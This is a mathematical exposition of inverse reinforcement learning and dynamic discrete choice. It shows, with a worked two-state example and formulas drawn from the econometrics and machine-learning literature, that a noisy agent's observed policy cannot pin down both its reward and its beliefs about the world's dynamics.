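# Constructing a reward that makes any observed policy optimal under any assumed dynamics

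## What does a policy show about an agent who chooses noisily?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants, expressed as a reward, from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an engineer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Economists have long studied nearly the same problem as the inverse one under the name dynamic discrete choice, mainly to predict how people would respond to taxes or prices that nobody has tried yet. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they have converged on much the same mathematics. Most work in either field assumes that the agent knows how the world responds to its actions. Without that assumption, the observer must infer both the agent's wants and its beliefs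 from a single record of behaviour.

The trouble appears even in a small example with two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "go". "Stay" leaves the agent where it is and "go" moves it to the other state. Over a long period, an observer finds that the agent chooses "stay" 80% of the time in A and "go" 80% of the time in B. From either state it has an 80% chance of being in A at the next step, so it spends about four fifths of its time there. The obvious explanation is that the agent likes A and is a little careless. Another is that it wants B but has the two actions the wrong way round, so it mostly fails to get what it wants. It usually picks "stay" in A because it expects to move to B, and "go" in B because it expects to remain there. Both explanations predict the same actions with the same frequencies.

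An agent that learned from experience would notice that its beliefs about the dynamics were false, and an observer who saw its behaviour change would have more evidence. The basic problem leaves learning out and holds the beliefs fixed. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, make the same assumption and defend it for someone who has practised with a machine and still finds the controls unintuitive. In one of their simulations, users navigate a seven-by-seven grid with scrambled action labels, so "left" might move them down. This is the confusion from the two-state example on a larger scale. They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft with thrusters. The players acted as if gravity were weaker than it was, and the model of the game that best explained their play ran slower than the real one. When software used that model to guess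 where players meant to go and then took them there, they landed more often and crashed less. So attributing a false model of the world to real people can be useful. But the researchers already knew what the players wanted, which is unknown in the two-state example.

### The decision problem

The standard setting is a Markov decision process with n states and k actions. At each step, the agent sees the current state s, chooses an action a, and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. The true dynamics, P(s′|s,a), are the actual values of these probabilities. The reward r(s,a) measures how much the agent likes taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, is the weight the agent puts on reward one step later. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

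The observed agent, usually called the demonstrator, plans its actions using its believed dynamics, P̂(s′|s,a), which may differ from the true dynamics, P. P determines where those actions actually lead. In the example, P is deterministic, and P̂ is either the same as P or P with the two actions swapped.

Economists call the assumption that P̂ equals P "rational expectations". Rawat and Rust describe it as strong, but also convenient because an observer with enough data can estimate P from the transitions and then treat the agent's beliefs as known. Some econometric work drops this assumption. For example, An, Hu and Xiao (2021), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, let beliefs about transitions differ from the objective probabilities and apply their method to panel data on women's work.

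An agent that maximises expected discounted reward always takes the best action in each state, unless actions are exactly tied. Without a tie, the 80–20 split in the example would refute this model, so explaining the split requires some account of noise.

### The softmax rule

Machine learning usually models a noisy agent as one that gets a bonus for randomising its choices. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + λH(π(·|s)), where H is the entropy of its choice probabilities, −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), with natural logarithms. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The temperature λ > 0 sets the weight of the entropy bonus.

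Write v(s) for the soft value of state s, meaning the most the agent expects to collect from there on, bonus included, when it plans with P̂. Write Q(s,a) for what it expects if it takes action a now and behaves optimally afterwards. Three equations then describe the agent:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) v(s′)

v(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ)

The first two together make up the soft Bellman equation, and the third is the softmax rule. The first only adds today's reward to the discounted value of tomorrow's state. The other two take a short proof. Fix a state, drop it from the notation, and let p be any choice probabilities the agent might use. It wants p to make

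Σₐ p(a)Q(a) − λ Σₐ p(a) log p(a)

as large as possible. Define v and π by the second and third equations. The numbers π(a) are positive, and they sum to one because v was chosen to make them do so. Rearranging the third equation gives Q(a) = v + λ log π(a), and putting this into the objective turns it into

v − λ Σₐ p(a) log(p(a)/π(a)).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from π, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals π. So the agent does best by choosing π, which gives it v.

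Although v depends on Q and Q depends on v, these equations have exactly one solution. If the guess for v changes by at most Δ in every state, each Q changes by at most γΔ. The log of the sum of exponentials never changes by more than the largest change among its inputs, so the new v also changes by at most γΔ. Since γ < 1, repeating the calculation shrinks the difference between any two starting guesses toward zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives this argument in full. A reward and a set of believed dynamics therefore determine one policy, and all of the ambiguity is in inferring the reward and dynamics from the policy.

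The agent almost always takes its best action when the temperature λ is close to zero, and its choices become closer to uniformly random as λ grows. At any positive temperature, every action has a nonzero probability, so a policy that never takes some action does not fit the model exactly.

Here, "Boltzmann-rational" describes an agent that obeys the three equations above and so allows for its own future noise when it looks ahead. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this a maximal causal entropy agent. The paper uses "Boltzmann-rational" for an agent that applies softmax to the ordinary Q, which is calculated as if the agent will act perfectly from the next step on.

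The two stories about A and B can now be checked with numbers. Set λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. In the first story the agent knows the true dynamics and gets a reward of 1.54 (log 4 divided by 0.9) for each step it spends in A, and nothing in B. In the second it believes the actions are reversed and gets the 1.54 in B instead. Solving the equations gives:

| Story | State | Q for "stay" | Q for "go" | v | Probability of "stay" |
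|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants A, true beliefs | A | 17.41 | 16.03 | 17.63 | 0.8 |
| Wants A, true beliefs | B | 14.48 | 15.87 | 16.09 | 0.2 |
| Wants B, reversed beliefs | A | 15.87 | 14.48 | 16.09 | 0.8 |
| Wants B, reversed beliefs | B | 16.03 | 17.41 | 17.63 | 0.2 |

The last column is the observed policy in both cases, and the match is exact.

### Two readings of the noise

Rawat and Rust contrast the entropy bonus with the explanation that economists prefer, in which the agent does not randomise. Before each choice, the agent learns a number ε(a) for every action, representing its taste for that action at that moment, and takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). Its choices look random to the observer only because the observer never sees ε(a).

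The formula comes out the same if the tastes follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail to the right. Let them be independent across actions and over time, with scale λ and mean zero. Then Q(a) + ε(a) falls below a number x with probability exp(−exp(−(x − m(a))/λ)), where m(a) is Q(a) minus a constant (about 0.577λ) that brings the mean of the shock to zero. For all the totals to fall below x, each of them must, so the probabilities multiply:

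exp(−S exp(−x/λ)), with S = Σₐ exp(m(a)/λ).

This is again a Gumbel distribution, with mean λ log Σₐ exp(Q(a)/λ), the soft value v. So v is the value the agent expects from a state before it learns its tastes there.

The probability density for action a winning with a total of x is the density of its total at x times the chance that every other total is below x. This product equals exp(m(a)/λ) times a factor that is the same for every action. Integrating over all x therefore gives probabilities proportional to exp(m(a)/λ), and hence to exp(Q(a)/λ), which is the softmax rule.

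In this reading, the entropy term is the average taste shock of the actions the agent takes. The agent chooses an action only when its shock is high enough relative to the others, and the average shock of an action chosen with probability π(a|s) is −λ log π(a|s). The agent in A picks "stay" with an average shock of 0.22 and the rarer "go" with an average shock of 1.61. Weighting these by how often the agent picks each action gives 0.50, the entropy of an 80–20 split. If the shocks had some other mean, every value would shift by the same constant and the policy would not change.

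Kang concludes that no record of states and actions can distinguish the two readings, though they have different implications for the agent. On the economists' reading, the agent is not making a mistake the one time in five that it leaves A, because "go" was the better choice at that moment. Rawat and Rust also doubt that the bonus is realistic psychology, since it is unclear to them why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. One answer, from Pitis (2026) in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, is that the bonus is the value of being able to choose for oneself instead of having an outcome imposed. Pitis derives the softmax rule from axioms, chiefly that the relative odds of two actions should not depend on which other actions are available. The derivation needs at least three actions, so softmax remains an assumption in the two-action example. The dispute hardly matters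 to an observer trying to recover rewards and beliefs, because both readings lead to the same equations.

### Differences in Q, and no levels

Suppose the observer knows π exactly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, separate the statistical task of estimating the policy from the logical task of inferring the reward. The first is easy in principle, because the observer can count how often the agent takes each action in each state, and these frequencies converge to π as long as the agent keeps returning to every state. With finite data, errors in the estimated policy affect the inferred reward. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the policy first and then bound this effect. Assuming no sampling error favors the observer, and more observations of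 the same kind cannot resolve any ambiguity that remains.

Take the softmax rule for two actions in the same state and divide one by the other. The value v(s) cancels, and

λ log(π(a|s)/π(a′|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′).

The log of the odds between two actions therefore equals how much better one looks to the agent than the other. This inversion goes back to the economists Hotz and Miller in 1993, according to *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018). In the example, the odds are four to one for "stay" in A and four to one for "go" in B, so the favored action in each state looks better by log 4, or about 1.39. With n states and k actions, the observer gets n(k − 1) such differences, and the policy contains no further information because it can be rebuilt from them.

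The policy doesn't show the level of Q. Adding the same amount c to Q for every action in a state also raises v there by c, so Q − v and the policy don't change. In the table, Q for "stay" in state A is 17.41 in one story and 15.87 in the other, but Q for "go" is 1.39 lower in both, so behaviour in A is the same. An agent for whom A is the good place and an agent stuck there against its will can therefore make the same choices in A.

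The policy also doesn't determine the scale of the rewards. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature λ doubles each Q but leaves Q/λ, and therefore the policy, unchanged. As Pitis notes, choices identify only the product of the inverse temperature and the scale of the rewards. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, and the usual remedy is to treat λ as given.

The lost level does more damage, because the agent's beliefs act through it. Writing out the difference in Q with the first of the three equations gives

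Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) = r(s,a) − r(s,a′) + γ Σₛ′ [P̂(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a′)] v(s′).

The observer knows the left side of the equation but can't separately see the immediate rewards, the believed dynamics and the state values on the right. In both stories about A and B, the reward depends only on the state, so the immediate rewards cancel. The 1.39 in state A must then equal 0.9 times the difference in value between the state the agent expects after "stay" and the one it expects after "go". Reversing both the agent's beliefs about where the actions lead and which state has the higher value leaves this product unchanged. An agent that enjoys choosing "stay" in A and "go" in B for their own sake, by the right amounts, would also produce the same 80–20 splits, whatever it believed about where those actions lead.

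## How is a reward built for any policy and any dynamics?

The observer can't infer the agent's beliefs or state values from the policy, but can choose any believed dynamics P̂ and, for each state s, any number v(s) as its soft value. The rewards are then the only unknowns in the equation for Q, so the observer can solve for them directly. Cao and colleagues proved that an agent with the resulting reward behaves exactly as observed.

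### The theorem

Take a policy π that gives every action a positive probability in every state, and fix λ > 0 and γ < 1. For any dynamics P̂ and any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward under which π is the agent's optimal policy and v is its soft value:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) v(s′)

The first term gives more reward to actions the agent takes often than to those it takes rarely. Adding v(s) raises or lowers the reward of every action in state s by the same amount, which sets the state's value without affecting the choice made there. The last term subtracts the value the agent expects from the next state, so an action it takes because of where it leads needs less reward of its own.

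Only this reward makes π optimal with soft value v under the assumed dynamics P̂. If an agent follows π and has soft value v, the softmax rule gives Q(s,a) = v(s) + λ log π(a|s). By definition, Q(s,a) also equals r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) v(s′). Setting the two expressions equal and solving for r(s,a) gives the formula.

The other half of the proof needs more care. An agent with this reward works out its own soft value, and that might not be the v that the observer made up. So try v in the soft Bellman equation. The agent's Q would be

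Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) v(s′) = v(s) + λ log π(a|s),

because the terms containing P̂ cancel. The soft value that follows from this Q is

λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) = λ log [exp(v(s)/λ) Σₐ π(a|s)] = v(s),

since the probabilities π(a|s) sum to one. So v solves the equation. The contraction argument from the previous section shows that the equation has only one solution, which means that v really is the agent's soft value. The softmax rule then gives exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ) = π(a|s), the observed policy.

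Cao and colleagues instead finish the proof by looking at the gap between the agent's actual soft value and v in the states where it is smallest and largest. Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of some exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, implies that both gaps are zero. In both versions of the proof, the policy must give every action a nonzero probability. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an action that the agent never takes would need an infinite penalty.

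Their theorem concerns the agent's actual environment, with known transition probabilities. But the proof requires only that P̂(·|s,a) be a probability distribution over next states for each state and action, whether or not it is the true one. The agent may believe that its actions do nothing, that every action leads to B, or that a coin toss determines the next state. For each of these beliefs and any choice of v, there is a reward that makes the observed policy exactly optimal. So if the observer accepts any reward, no policy of this kind can be evidence against any belief about the dynamics.

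### The example with made-up values

In the two-state example, keep λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and choose v(A) = 1 and v(B) = 0. If the actions work as named, "stay" in A leads back to A, and its reward is log 0.8 + 1 − 0.9 × 1, or −0.12. If the agent thinks the actions are reversed, it expects "stay" to take it to B, which is worth nothing. There is then nothing to subtract, and the reward is log 0.8 + 1, or 0.78. The other rewards follow in the same way:

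| State | Action | Probability | Reward if actions work as named | Reward if actions are reversed | Q in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0.8 | −0.12 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| A | go | 0.2 | −0.61 | −1.51 | −0.61 |
| B | stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | −2.51 | −1.61 |
| B | go | 0.8 | −1.12 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

We can check the last column by adding the discounted value of the expected next state to each reward. For "stay" in A, this gives −0.12 + 0.9 = 0.78 under the true dynamics and 0.78 + 0 = 0.78 under the reversed ones. The exponentials of the two Q values in A are 2.17 and 0.54, which sum to 2.72. The logarithm of that sum is 1, the chosen v(A), and the agent picks "stay" 80% of the time because 2.17 is 80% of the sum. In B the exponentials are 0.2 and 0.8, which sum to 1, so the soft value is 0 and the agent picks "go" 80% of the time. Both sets of rewards therefore produce the observed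 policy.

Adding 3 to each of these rewards would raise both soft values by 30 and leave the policy unchanged, so it doesn't matter that most of them are negative.

Unlike the agent from the previous section that wanted B, the agent with reversed beliefs in this table values A more than B. It thinks "stay" will take it out of A, but it still chooses "stay" four times out of five because it likes the action itself. To be chosen that often in A, "stay" has to look better than "go" by 1.39 overall. An agent that knows the true dynamics gets 0.90 of this from the prospect of remaining in A, so the action needs to be only 0.49 more rewarding. An agent with reversed beliefs expects to lose 0.90 by choosing "stay", so the action has to be 2.29 more rewarding. An observer who learned that the agent's beliefs were reversed would therefore still not know which state it prefers.

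The formula also covers the two stories from the previous section, in which the reward depended only on the state. Setting v(A) = 17.63 and v(B) = 16.09 with the true dynamics recovers a reward of 1.54 in A and 0 in B. Most other choices of v produce rewards that also depend on the action.

### One reward that fits every belief

Now set v to zero in every state. The last two terms of the formula vanish, leaving

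r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s).

In the example, this reward is −0.22 for the common action in each state and −1.61 for the rare one. It doesn't depend on P̂ or γ, so the same four numbers make the policy optimal whether the agent knows how the actions work, thinks their effects are reversed, or thinks they do nothing.

There is a direct way to see why. Suppose the agent has this reward and considers using some other choice probabilities p in a state. Its expected reward there, with the entropy bonus, is

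λ Σₐ p(a) log π(a|s) − λ Σₐ p(a) log p(a),

which is −λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from π. This is zero if p equals π and negative otherwise. So the agent can at best break even at each step, and it does so by following π. In the example it loses 0.50 on average in reward and gets 0.50 back as the bonus. Its prospects are the same in every state, so it has no reason to care where its actions lead, and its beliefs about that make no difference.

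If γ is above zero, no other reward works under every set of beliefs, apart from those that differ by an added constant. A reward that works under every set of beliefs must work for an agent that thinks no action ever changes the state. Only the immediate rewards can separate the actions for that agent, so the reward must be λ log π(a|s) plus some amount c(s) that depends only on the state. The reward must also work for an agent in state s that thinks one action keeps it there while the others send it to another state x for good. The immediate rewards already account for the odds between actions, so s and x must have the same soft value. By the formula, the soft value is c(s)/(1 − γ) in s and c(x)/(1 − γ) in x, so c(s) = c(x). The same argument works for any two states, so c is constant.

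An agent with the reward λ log π looks short-sighted, since it always acts on its immediate reward and never gives up anything now for something better later. It isn't impatient, because γ can be as close to one as you like. The planning has moved into the reward. If the agent's real reward is r and its real soft value is v, rearranging the theorem gives

λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) v(s′) − v(s).

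So λ log π already includes everything the agent expects to follow from the action. If a chess player gives up a queen to win ten moves later, using λ log π as the reward would amount to saying that the player simply enjoys giving up queens in that position.

Rawat and Rust call log π the "trivial estimator" of the reward, since it fits any observed behaviour perfectly without revealing what the agent wants. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, call it a pseudo-reward and find a use for it that depends on the agent's beliefs being true. Some methods also produce this kind of reward unintentionally. In one common version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the probability of a whole sequence of states and actions grows with the exponential of its total reward. Cao and colleagues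 point out that this matches a softmax agent only if the soft value is the same everywhere, so the method implicitly assumes that the demonstrator is short-sighted. The method can still fit the policy, because the policy does not constrain v.

### Trading beliefs for rewards

The theorem also shows how to change the agent's supposed beliefs without changing anything it does. Suppose that dynamics P and reward r rationalize the policy, with soft value v. Write out the formula for P, write it out again for P̂ with the same v, and subtract. The policy term and v(s) cancel, and the reward that goes with P̂ is

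r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ [P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)] v(s′).

We call this the exchange formula. If the new beliefs lower an action's expected discounted future value, the formula adds the difference to the action's immediate reward, and if they raise it, the formula subtracts the difference. Every Q-value therefore stays the same. In the table, each reward in the reversed column differs from the one beside it by 0.9, which is γ times the difference in value between A and B.

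If the Lunar Lander players who seemed to underestimate gravity were exactly Boltzmann-rational, an observer could instead claim that they understood gravity perfectly and had particular preferences about when to fire the engine. The exchange formula would express those preferences as one number for each situation and control, and the predicted play would be identical. The preferences might look absurd, but only a restriction on rewards would rule them out.

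Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a closely related formula to identify an unknown reward. Their two experts share a reward but act in different environments, and therefore follow different policies. Writing the reward once for each expert and setting the two expressions equal gives equations for the unknown values, which sometimes have only one solution up to a constant. Here there is only one policy and the reward is free to change, so no such equations constrain v.

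How much does the reward have to change? Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so subtracting the same number from every v(s′) leaves the sum in the exchange formula as it was. Subtract the midpoint between the largest and smallest values. No remaining value is then larger in size than half the spread of v, and so

|r̂(s,a) − r(s,a)| ≤ γ × D(s,a) × (max v − min v).

Here D(s,a) is the total variation distance between the two next-state distributions, which is half the sum over next states of |P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)|. It is zero when the distributions agree and one when they have no next state in common. In the example, the true and reversed dynamics disagree completely, so D is 1. The spread of v is also 1, and the bound is 0.9, which equals the change in the table.

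The spread of v can be much larger than the spread of the rewards. An agent that chooses its actions uniformly at random gets at least the smallest reward plus λ log k at every step, and no policy can average more than the largest reward plus λ log k. The spread of v is therefore at most the spread of the rewards divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, the bound on the change in reward becomes 9 × D times the spread of the rewards. If the agent misplaces a tenth of the probability, explaining the mistake as a preference may require a change nearly as large as the whole range of the original rewards. With γ = 0.99, misplacing a hundredth is enough. The worst case is a choice that permanently determines whether the agent ends up in the best state or the worst. If all states are worth about the same, even large mistakes about the dynamics can be explained by small differences in reward, and with the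 reward λ log π they require no change at all.

The exchange formula changes the beliefs while keeping the soft value v fixed. An observer can also keep the beliefs fixed and add a function h(s) to v, which changes the reward by h(s) − γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) h(s′). Machine learning researchers call this potential-based reward shaping, which Rawat and Rust trace to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues. Together, the two operations can turn any consistent pair of beliefs and reward into any other. Shaping first replaces the old soft value with the new one, and the exchange formula then replaces the old beliefs with the new ones.

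### What the economists assumed

Economists knew decades ago that choices do not determine rewards. Magnac and Thesmar, in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), credit the general result to Rust's *Structural estimation of markov decision processes* (1994). They also credit Manski's *Dynamic choice in social settings* (1993) with a proof that choices alone cannot reveal the discount factor γ, because any model in which people plan ahead has a static counterpart, with γ = 0, that predicts the same choices. For a softmax agent, for example, the reward λ log π fits the policy at every value of γ, including zero.

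Magnac and Thesmar wanted to know exactly how much the choices leave open. Their model has two periods, and the taste shocks can follow any suitable distribution, not just the Gumbel. Proposition 2 in their paper begins by fixing four things:

- the discount factor
- the distribution of the shocks
- the current payoff of one reference action
- the value of that same action in the next period

Exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions then fits the observed choices. But fixing the four things differently gives another set that fits equally well, and the data cannot determine which set is right. In the softmax model, setting the reference action's payoffs is another way of choosing v.

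The theorem shows that a suitable reward always exists and that it is not unique. Tang (2009), in *Rationalizable Counterfactual Choice Probabilities in Dynamic Binary Choice Processes*, proved existence for agents with two actions and an infinite horizon. Even if the observer knows the distribution of the shocks, any pattern of choice probabilities fits the model for some payoffs, so no pattern can refute it. Tang believed this was the first formal proof, and argued that one was needed because a system with more unknowns than equations can still have no solution. For softmax agents, the formula of Cao and colleagues proves existence by giving a solution explicitly.

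All of these proofs assume that the agent's beliefs are true. Magnac and Thesmar state this assumption explicitly and call it perfect expectations, another name for rational expectations. It means that the beliefs don't have to be identified. But an agent that always takes its best action never sees where the other actions would have led, so it cannot learn the true dynamics from its own experience. Magnac and Thesmar answer that it can learn by watching other people, provided that the shocks in one period are independent of the shocks in the next.

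Without the assumption of perfect expectations, the agent's beliefs are again unknown. The non-identification argument still holds, since the Bellman equations can be solved under any beliefs. In the softmax model, the observer now has a family of possible rewards for every P̂ instead of a single family, and each family has one member for each choice of v.

The observer also loses something that perfect expectations had secured. Magnac and Thesmar show that, once the discount factor and the shock distribution are fixed, choices do identify one comparison between plans. Let b be the reference action. One plan is to take action a now, b at the next step, and then whatever is best. The other is to take b now, b again at the next step, and then whatever is best. In the softmax model, the value of taking b at the next step is v(s′) + λ log π(b|s′). The first plan is therefore better than the second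 by

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) + γλ Σₛ′ [P̂(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,b)] log π(b|s′).

The observer can infer the difference in Q from the policy, and v no longer appears. If P̂ is the true dynamics, the observer knows every term, whatever the reward is. But if P̂ is unknown, so is the last term. For example, with "go" as the reference action and starting in A, the plan that begins with "stay" is better by 0.14 if the agent knows how the actions work, and by 2.63 if it believes their effects are reversed.

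The pseudo-reward of van der Laan and colleagues, log π, fails in the same way. They show that it can replace the unknown reward when comparing the values of two policies. The state values that separate log π from the true reward cancel on average from one step to the next along any path through the states. Only a term for the starting state remains, and it is the same for both policies. The values cancel only if the next states occur with the probabilities the agent planned with.

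If the agent starts in A and the reward is log π, staying in A forever scores 13.86 higher than moving to B and staying there. That difference is correct for the agent from the previous section that wants A and knows the true dynamics. For the agent that wants B and has the actions reversed, moving to B is better by 13.86. A helper that ranked the two policies by log π would keep this second agent in A, even though it wants to be in B.

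## How many pairs fit, and where do their predictions differ?

Every set of believed dynamics has rewards that fit the observed policy. To see how large the whole set of consistent pairs is, we can count free numbers. A policy has n(k − 1) of them, since the k probabilities in each state sum to one. A reward has nk, one for each state and action. The believed dynamics have nk(n − 1), because each state and action comes with a distribution over n next states, and the last probability follows from the others. With λ and γ known, the reward and the beliefs together have n²k unknowns, and the policy supplies n(k − 1) equations. That leaves

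n²k − n(k − 1) = nk(n − 1) + n.

| | Two-state example | 25 states, 4 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Free numbers in the policy | 2 | 75 |
| Free numbers in the reward | 4 | 100 |
| Free numbers in the believed dynamics | 4 | 2,400 |
| Dimension of the set of consistent pairs | 6 | 2,425 |

Subtraction of this kind gives the right total here because the theorem rules out equations that repeat or contradict each other. Choices of P̂ and v correspond one-to-one with consistent pairs. In the total, nk(n − 1) counts the free parameters in P̂, and n counts those in v.

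Rawat and Rust count the unknowns slightly differently, as 1 + n(k − 1) + n²k, where the 1 is the discount factor. They treat every transition probability as free, although one in each distribution is determined by the others, and count only k − 1 rewards per state. Counting k rewards per state and n − 1 probabilities per distribution gives 1 + n²k, which is 9 instead of 11 in the two-state example and 2,501 instead of 2,576 in the larger one. Either way, there are far more unknowns than equations.

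Most of the freedom is in the agent's beliefs about the dynamics. In the larger problem, assuming that the agent knows the true dynamics removes 2,400 of the 2,425 dimensions. The remaining 25 are the n free values that Cao and colleagues count for a known environment, and one of those is harmless, since adding a constant to v only adds a constant to the reward. The values can be as large as the observer likes, whereas beliefs are probabilities and must lie between zero and one.

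### Rewards that fit the same beliefs

If the beliefs P̂ stay fixed, the observer can still change the reward by potential-based shaping, which for any function h of the state adds

h(s) − γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) h(s′).

This amounts to adding h(s) to the agent's reward in each state and subtracting γh(s′) for the state it moves to. At the next step the agent receives h(s′), which is discounted to γh(s′), so the two terms cancel. Over the whole future, only the first term, h(s), is left. Every plan that starts in s gains this same amount, so the same plans remain optimal.

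For a softmax agent with known beliefs, shaping produces every reward that fits the observed policy. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies of agents that choose without noise, but Cao and colleagues point out that it doesn't produce every reward that fits such an agent's policy.

There is more freedom if the reward can also depend on where the agent ends up. Write this reward as R(s,a,s′). An agent planning with P̂ cares only about its average over the next states it expects,

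r(s,a) = Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) R(s,a,s′).

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call any change in R that preserves these averages S′-redistribution. For example, it might raise the reward for one possible outcome of an action and lower it for another. It can also change the reward for an impossible transition by any amount, because that reward has no weight in the average. Skalse and Abate combine shaping and redistribution into one class of changes. For a softmax agent with known beliefs, two rewards give the same policy exactly when their averages differ by shaping, so this class contains every change that preserves the policy.

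The new reward has n²k numbers instead of nk, but the policy supplies no more equations than before. The set of consistent pairs therefore gains another nk(n − 1) dimensions, bringing the total to 10 in the two-state example and 4,825 with 25 states and 4 actions.

Some of these rewards fit every belief. Take any v and let

R(s,a,s′) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γv(s′).

Averaging the new reward over the next states gives the inversion formula for whatever P̂ the agent holds, so π is always optimal. Among rewards that depend only on the state and action, λ log π is the only one with this property, up to a constant, as shown in the previous section, but the new reward also depends on the next state. In the example with v(A) = 1 and v(B) = 0, the new reward is −0.12 if "stay" in A leaves the agent in A and 0.78 if it takes the agent to B. The earlier table lists these values in two separate reward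 columns, and the new reward combines them.

### Can one reward serve two sets of beliefs?

Return to rewards that depend only on the state and action, and take two sets of dynamics, P and P̂. Each has its own n-dimensional family of rewards that fit the policy. A reward belongs to both families if it comes from some v under P and from some w under P̂. The policy term is the same in both formulas, so it cancels, leaving

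v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) = w(s) − γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) w(s′) for every s and a.

Cao and colleagues derive the same equation from a different problem. They consider two agents with the same reward, each of which knows its own environment, and ask when the reward can be recovered from the two policies together. They call the environments value-distinguishing if v or w is constant in every solution of the equation. The problem here, by contrast, has one policy and two possible beliefs about one environment.

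If v equals a constant c in every state, the left side is (1 − γ)c. By the usual contraction argument, w must then also equal c in every state, so the shared reward is λ log π + (1 − γ)c. For a value-distinguishing pair of beliefs, the two families therefore share only rewards of the form λ log π plus a constant. An observer who knew the reward could tell which of the two beliefs the agent held, unless the reward had this form.

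The true and reversed dynamics in the two-state example are such a pair. Let d = v(A) − v(B) and e = w(A) − w(B). Subtracting the equation for "go" in A from the one for "stay" in A gives d = −e. Subtracting the equation for "go" in B from the one for "go" in A gives (1 + γ)d = (1 − γ)e. Together these imply 2d = 0, so d and e are both zero.

Smaller mistakes leave more overlap. Suppose the agent is right about at least one action in every state. For those actions the equation says that v − w in a state equals γ times its expected value at the next step. Only v − w = 0 satisfies this, so v = w. What remains of the equation is

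Σₛ′ [P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)] v(s′) = 0

for each state and action that the agent is wrong about. In other words, the mistake must not change the expected value of the next state. An agent that is wrong about a single action in a single state faces just one such condition, so with 25 states, 24 of the 25 dimensions of rewards are common to the true and the false beliefs. For example, someone who misremembers which of two equally good cafés a road leads to can have the same reward and the same policy as someone who remembers correctly.

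Even when only constants solve the equation exactly, other values may nearly solve it. Cao and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated policies and transitions then have a large effect on the inferred reward. Similarly, one reward can almost fit both sets of beliefs here, and an observer with a limited record of behaviour may not notice that the fit is inexact.

### What happens when the beliefs are corrected?

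All consistent pairs predict the same behaviour as long as the agent's beliefs and circumstances stay the same. Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity about a reward matters only if the rewards that fit the data lead to different results in the intended use. An observer who wants to imitate the agent in the same environment can therefore pick any pair. The choice matters when the agent's beliefs or circumstances change. In the simplest case, someone shows the agent what its actions really do.

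Suppose the agent keeps its reward and plans again with the true dynamics. In the two-state example, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 as before, and "stay" in A and "go" in B always have the same probability as each other:

| Reward | Original beliefs | "Stay" in A before | "Stay" in A after | Time in A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 in A, 0 in B | true | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0 in A, 1.54 in B | reversed | 80% | 20% | 20% |
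| From v(A) = 1, v(B) = 0 | reversed | 80% | 96% | 96% |
| λ log π | any | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The agent in the second row wanted B all along and now knows how to get there. The agent in the third row prefers A and likes choosing "stay" there for its own sake. Once it learns that "stay" also keeps it in A, it has a second reason to choose it. An observer who adopted the reward λ log π would predict no change in behavior and conclude that teaching the agent was pointless.

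The second and third agents began with the same false beliefs and the same behaviour. To see how far apart such agents can end up, let δ be v(A) − v(B) before the correction. Under the reversed beliefs, the inversion formula makes the immediate reward for "stay" in A larger than that for "go" by log 4 + 0.9δ. After the correction, "stay" in A and "go" in B both lead to A, and the first pays δ more than the second. "Go" in A and "stay" in B both lead to B, and again the first pays δ more. So A is still worth δ more than B, and the prospect of remaining there adds another 0.9δ to the appeal of "stay". The new log odds of "stay" in A are therefore

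log 4 + 1.8δ.

With δ = −1.54 the new probability is 20%, and with δ = 1 it is 96%. Since the old policy puts no limit on δ, the new probability could be anything between zero and one, even though the observer knows the agent's old and new beliefs exactly.

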